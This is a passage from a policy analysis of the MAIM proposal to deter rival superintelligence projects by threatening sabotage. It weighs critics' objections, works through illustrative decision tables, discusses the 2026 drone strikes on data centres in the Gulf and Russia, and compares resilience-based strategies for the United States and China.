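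Inspections would reduce the errors. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI points out that this is circular, since a state needs inspections to know when to make the threat. A state could instead threaten targets that are easier to find, such as other industries, but that is closer to ordinary blackmail and more likely to start a war.

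Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals haven't specified how bad the attack would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja add that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopted MAIM.

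The power grid is a weak example, because everyone would recognise a national blackout, whereas AI progress may involve no comparable event. The grid case may also be another success like Kuwait, where we can't tell whether anyone meant to attack. Their last point is stronger. A frightened government might attack an AI project on poor evidence even if it had never heard of MAIM, so agreed warnings and inspections could still be better than neither.

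*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay Mazarr wrote for a RAND project, questions whether there will be a decisive moment. Mazarr expects AI to improve gradually and unevenly, with years between many discoveries and their practical use. In that case, no single advance would justify a war. If he is wrong and progress is sudden, the threatening state may have good reason to attack but no time to learn that it does.

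### Whether sabotage would make the target stop

Mazarr, Mueller and their RAND colleague Iskander Rehman raised another problem in 2025, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that halts its AI programme loses about as much as a state whose programme is destroyed, so it might as well continue and hope that the attack never comes or fails.

The earlier rule for compliance can be extended to show when this objection holds. Let V be what the finished project is worth to the target, s the chance that sabotage stops it, and k the money the target would save by giving up now. As before, H is any further harm from punishment, p is the chance of suffering it after refusing and a the chance of suffering it after complying. The target stops if

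sV + k + (p − a) × H > V

If sabotage threatens only the project, H is zero. The target then stops only if the expected benefit of continuing, (1 − s)V, is less than its cost, k. The figures in the table are invented.

| Situation | V | s | k | (p − a) × H | Left side of the rule | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage would probably only delay the project | 100 | 0.3 | 10 | 0 | 40 | Continues |
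| Sabotage would probably succeed | 100 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 | 90 | Continues |
| The same, but the threatening state halts its own project too | 40 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 | 42 | Stops |
| Sabotage would probably fail, but wider punishment is likely and the promise of relief is firm | 100 | 0.3 | 10 | 70 | 110 | Stops |
| The same punishment with a doubtful promise | 100 | 0.3 | 10 | 30 | 70 | Continues |

In the second row, an 80 per cent chance of losing the project isn't enough to deter, because the prize is much larger than the remaining cost. In the third row, most of the project's value is assumed to lie in not letting the rival get there first. If the rival stops as well, that part of the value disappears and the same sabotage threat works. Under MAIM, getting both sides to stop may therefore matter more than the threat of sabotage.

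The critics expect s to be low. MIRI notes that developers monitor training closely and can return to a saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In exercises that simulate an AI race, players representing the United States and China have often slowed each other's projects through sabotage, but MIRI's author had not seen a game in which even physical strikes halted the work. These exercises reflect the judgement of players and referees rather than the results of real attacks, and MIRI acknowledges that the sample is small.

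Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage threats would be useful even against a state determined to continue its project, because the state would have to spend money on protection and might choose less dangerous research methods to avoid provoking an attack. Both effects are plausible, but the original demand has still failed if the project continues more slowly.

MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Both are easier to watch and slower to replace. But a government would then be threatening force against facilities that also serve ordinary businesses, long before anyone could show that the facilities were dangerous.

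### The attacks on data centres in 2026

Two wars offer some evidence about how well data centres survive attack. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. In September Amazon said it could not restore data stored only at two of these sites. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach. MSN's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reported that month that a site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline.

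In October Ukrainian drones hit three data centres owned by Yandex, the Russian internet company, and then one owned by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. The Yandex sites housed all three of the company's working supercomputers, and the Sberbank site was due to host Russia's biggest from 2027. Neither company would say whether the attacks had damaged any supercomputers, according to a Reuters story that KSL published as *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*. Yandex's taxi and delivery services reported disruptions, while Sberbank said its systems were working normally.

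These attacks show that fairly cheap weapons can put a large data centre out of action for months, and that recovery depends heavily on what the site was doing. A company with a copy of its payment system can run it in another city, but replacing a supercomputer requires thousands of specialised chips. Yandex's machines used American-designed chips that sanctions make hard to replace. The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) describes the attacks as a further blow to an industry already short of chips and electricity.

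Iran's and Ukraine's attacks on data centers are poor evidence about whether a threat would make a government stop developing AI. The attackers were already at war with their targets or their targets' partners, and neither campaign seems to have followed a demand to halt an AI project. Iran wanted to offset its military weakness by inflicting economic pain, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). Ukraine said it was responding to Russian attacks on its own data sites. Russia also lags well behind the leading AI powers, so nobody had reason to think it was about to build superintelligence.

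In October, Iran's security chief explicitly threatened to target data centres and undersea cables if fighting resumed. But he seems to have been trying to deter another attack on Iran, much as a government might by threatening oil refineries. He demanded nothing of the companies that ran the data centres.

### The six factors applied to the United States and China

The next table covers an American threat to attack a Chinese AI project and a Chinese threat to attack an American one. The second and third columns show each factor's likely effect on the chance that the target would stop. The fourth gives a rating of the evidence from past crises, and the last shows where the comparison with those crises is most likely to fail.

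| Factor | American threat against China | Chinese threat against the US | Evidence from past crises | Weakest step in the analogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local balance | Mixed: chips may be hard to replace, but sites are hard to infiltrate | Mostly weakens it: many distant sites, though security is poor | Moderate, for ground troops | A ratio of troops does not measure repair time |
| Stakes | Weakens it while the US leads | Strengthens it if China fears a decisive American lead | Moderate, mainly for major powers | Leaders must value a technology that does not yet exist |
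| Past conduct | Strengthens it slightly after the attacks on Iran | Little effect | Weak once a crisis has begun | Iran had no nuclear weapons |
| Alliances | Little effect unless the work moves abroad | Mixed: foreign sites are easier to hit but may bring in more states | Moderate before a crisis, weak during one | Treaties protect territory, not a company's computing |
| Present conduct | Strengthens it if the response is limited and the demand narrow | The same | Moderate, mainly for diplomacy | A covert attack cannot easily carry a message |
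| Assurance | Weakens it | Weakens it | Moderate, from a few cases | Nobody has verified a halt to AI development |

The local balance depends on whether the attacker can reach enough sites and keep them disabled for long enough. Suppose the attacker has an 80 per cent chance of disabling each site, and the project can continue as long as one survives. The attacker would then have an 80 per cent chance of stopping a project with one site, 51 per cent with three and 11 per cent with ten. But a very large training run may need several sites at once, and losing one could then slow the whole project.

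Experts who agree that data centres are fragile can still disagree about MAIM because they have different targets in mind. Hendrycks and colleagues envisage a project concentrated in a few enormous sites. Mazarr considers a whole national industry, and says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The American industry is larger and more varied, which makes it harder to disable. But Arnold considers American laboratories easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones, so China may have better prospects with covert sabotage than with open attack. China might take longer to replace lost chips, because the United States restricts their export.

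Estimates of the stakes depend mainly on how superintelligence would affect nuclear deterrence. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that it would not remove a rival's ability to retaliate. To avoid retaliation, a state would need either to destroy the rival's nuclear forces in one strike or to build a nearly perfect defence. The strike would require finding submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons all at once, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. Even against a perfect missile defence, the rival could smuggle bombs across the border or send them by underwater drone.

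Greater wealth and better conventional weapons would not solve the problem. The United States is already far ahead of North Korea in both, but has been unable to make it give up its nuclear weapons. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so the side that cares more can outbid the stronger one.

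Under the challenger's decision rule, a state attacks a rival's AI project if it expects attacking to be better than doing nothing. Suppose an attack is worth 0 to the threatening state if the target doesn't retaliate and −60 if it does, and the chance of retaliation is 70 per cent. The expected value of attacking is then −42. If the state expects to end up at its rival's mercy, it might value doing nothing at −80, so it attacks. If it agrees with Fearon that its nuclear weapons will still protect it, it might value doing nothing at −10, so it holds off.

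If Fearon is right, the threat to attack is less believable, since the threatening state has less to fear from waiting and more to fear from retaliation. The project is also worth less to the target, which should make it easier to give up. Fearon allows, however, that a lead in AI might briefly let one state disable another's conventional command systems, and he expects AI to make biological and chemical weapons easier for small groups to obtain. These effects also depend on the leaders involved accepting his argument. Mueller emphasizes in the same collection that a government may attack because it believes its rival is about to become invulnerable, even if that is technically impossible.

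The state that is behind, at present China, has more reason to make the threat, but it also has other options. Mueller suggests that China might let American companies pay for the discoveries, then copy them and put them to use faster. Wildeford and Delaney think China could probably steal an advanced model if it wanted to. A government that plans to copy or steal its rival's work has little reason to destroy it. Mazarr also reports that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual, and that neither side seems to be thinking in MAIM's terms so far.

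Chinese leaders judging an American threat by past conduct could look at America's recent attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, which show that it will bomb a programme it considers dangerous. They could also look at the early 1960s, when American officials seriously considered crippling the nuclear programme of China, a stronger opponent than Iran, but did not attack. China tested a bomb in 1964. American leaders have even less evidence of how China would act. China's intervention in Korea in 1950 showed that it would fight the United States near its own border, but this is weak evidence that it would strike American territory over an AI project.

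Alliances matter mainly because so much of the equipment is abroad. Taiwan is central to the production of advanced AI chips, so an attack on its factories would hurt American companies and tie the AI dispute to the older dispute over the island. It would do little to stop a project that already had its chips. A Chinese attack on American-owned data centres in a third state would turn direct deterrence into extended deterrence, the kind that the crisis data mostly cover. Companies may also move their work after attacks. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad* reports that Russian firms have sought backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus, which Ukraine could hit only by attacking another country.

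In past crises, defenders did better when they were firm about the main issue but left the challenger a way out. MAIM's escalation ladder seems to allow something similar, since a state can begin with a small attack and wait for a response. But the safest attacks are the least effective as warnings. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend covert sabotage partly because training runs often fail for innocent reasons, so the target may not notice an attack, and then it can't take the attack as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it. Such sabotage could make AI projects seem riskier in general, but the target would not know which activity to stop or whose promise of relief to trust.

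Deciding where to put data centres involves a similar conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues want them in remote areas so that an attack would kill fewer people. But Mueller notes that a state can make its threat to retaliate more believable by putting likely targets near civilians. Attacking a remote data centre would be less horrifying, and therefore perhaps more tempting.

Assurance is probably the hardest part of the demand to satisfy. It is easier with AI than with uranium in one respect, because a government that pauses a project can keep its chips and trained models and restart if its rival cheats. But that also makes a pause hard to verify. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain that civilian and military AI look nearly identical, so inspectors might need access to code and data that would also expose commercial and military secrets. An honest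 list of sites, like Iran's uranium records, would help an attacker choose its targets.

Even a sincere American promise might not be enough for China, or a Chinese one for the United States. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a project to face sabotage if any rival finds it too risky, so satisfying one government would not stop the others from sabotaging it. A state that stopped while its rival continued would also give up its best protection against the future it feared. A promise of a verified halt by both sides would help most, but neither side's threat can produce that by itself.

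### Resilience and restraint instead of threats to attack

Mueller asks how a leading AI power could avert an attack. It can protect its projects, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals and reward them for restraint. Protection costs money and slows the work, and it may not discourage an attack that takes few resources to try, such as hacking. Threatening retaliation is hard when attacks are small or anonymous. Rivals take time to believe reassurances, especially from a government that is racing to win.

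The three approaches also interfere with one another. If a state hardens its data centres, its rivals are less able to attack them and may worry more about what it will do with its AI. Mueller therefore favours measures that protect without threatening anyone, such as spare capacity and better ways to identify attackers. He also advises the leading state not to exaggerate the military power that AI will bring, though companies looking for investors have reason to exaggerate it.

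Mazarr proposes a strategy with similar elements, called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, watch each other's progress closely and keep investing so that neither fell decisively behind. The most important element is resilience, which includes dispersing and defending AI sites and better protecting society against AI-enabled attacks. Mazarr argues that nuclear deterrence kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM would make striking first a standing policy.

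*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience first. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks.) The strategy aims to let the United States withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI, without having to win the race or slow it down.

The crisis evidence gives these proposals some support. Forces that can block an attack but not launch one seem less likely to provoke incidents, and a dispersed data centre network is a fairly pure example of such a defence. But resilience addresses the fear of being attacked or dominated much more than the fear that a rival will lose control of its own AI, which was half of the original argument for MAIM. A state that makes its data centres impossible to disable also makes it harder for anyone to stop a dangerous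 project inside them. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to avoid hardening partly for this reason, and the disagreement is unlikely to be settled without judging how likely a loss of control is.

### When a state presses on despite the threat

Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge. Fearon's selection argument implies that this should prevent more projects from starting but leave fewer that a warning could still stop, because the governments that went ahead would be those that valued the prize most, feared their rivals most or had found a way to protect their projects.

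The argument has to be applied cautiously to current AI projects, because private companies run most of the American ones. These companies may be continuing because no government has made them weigh the risk of an attack, in which case their persistence isn't evidence of national resolve. Better evidence would be a government that learned of a specific threat and then moved its computing underground, dispersed it or took control of the project. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a rival that hardened its sites and refused to negotiate would have confirmed its hostile intentions. But the rival might instead have concluded that it would be attacked whatever it did. The two explanations call for opposite responses, because more pressure might stop a state that still doubted the threat but would only confirm the fears of one that doubted it would be spared if it complied.
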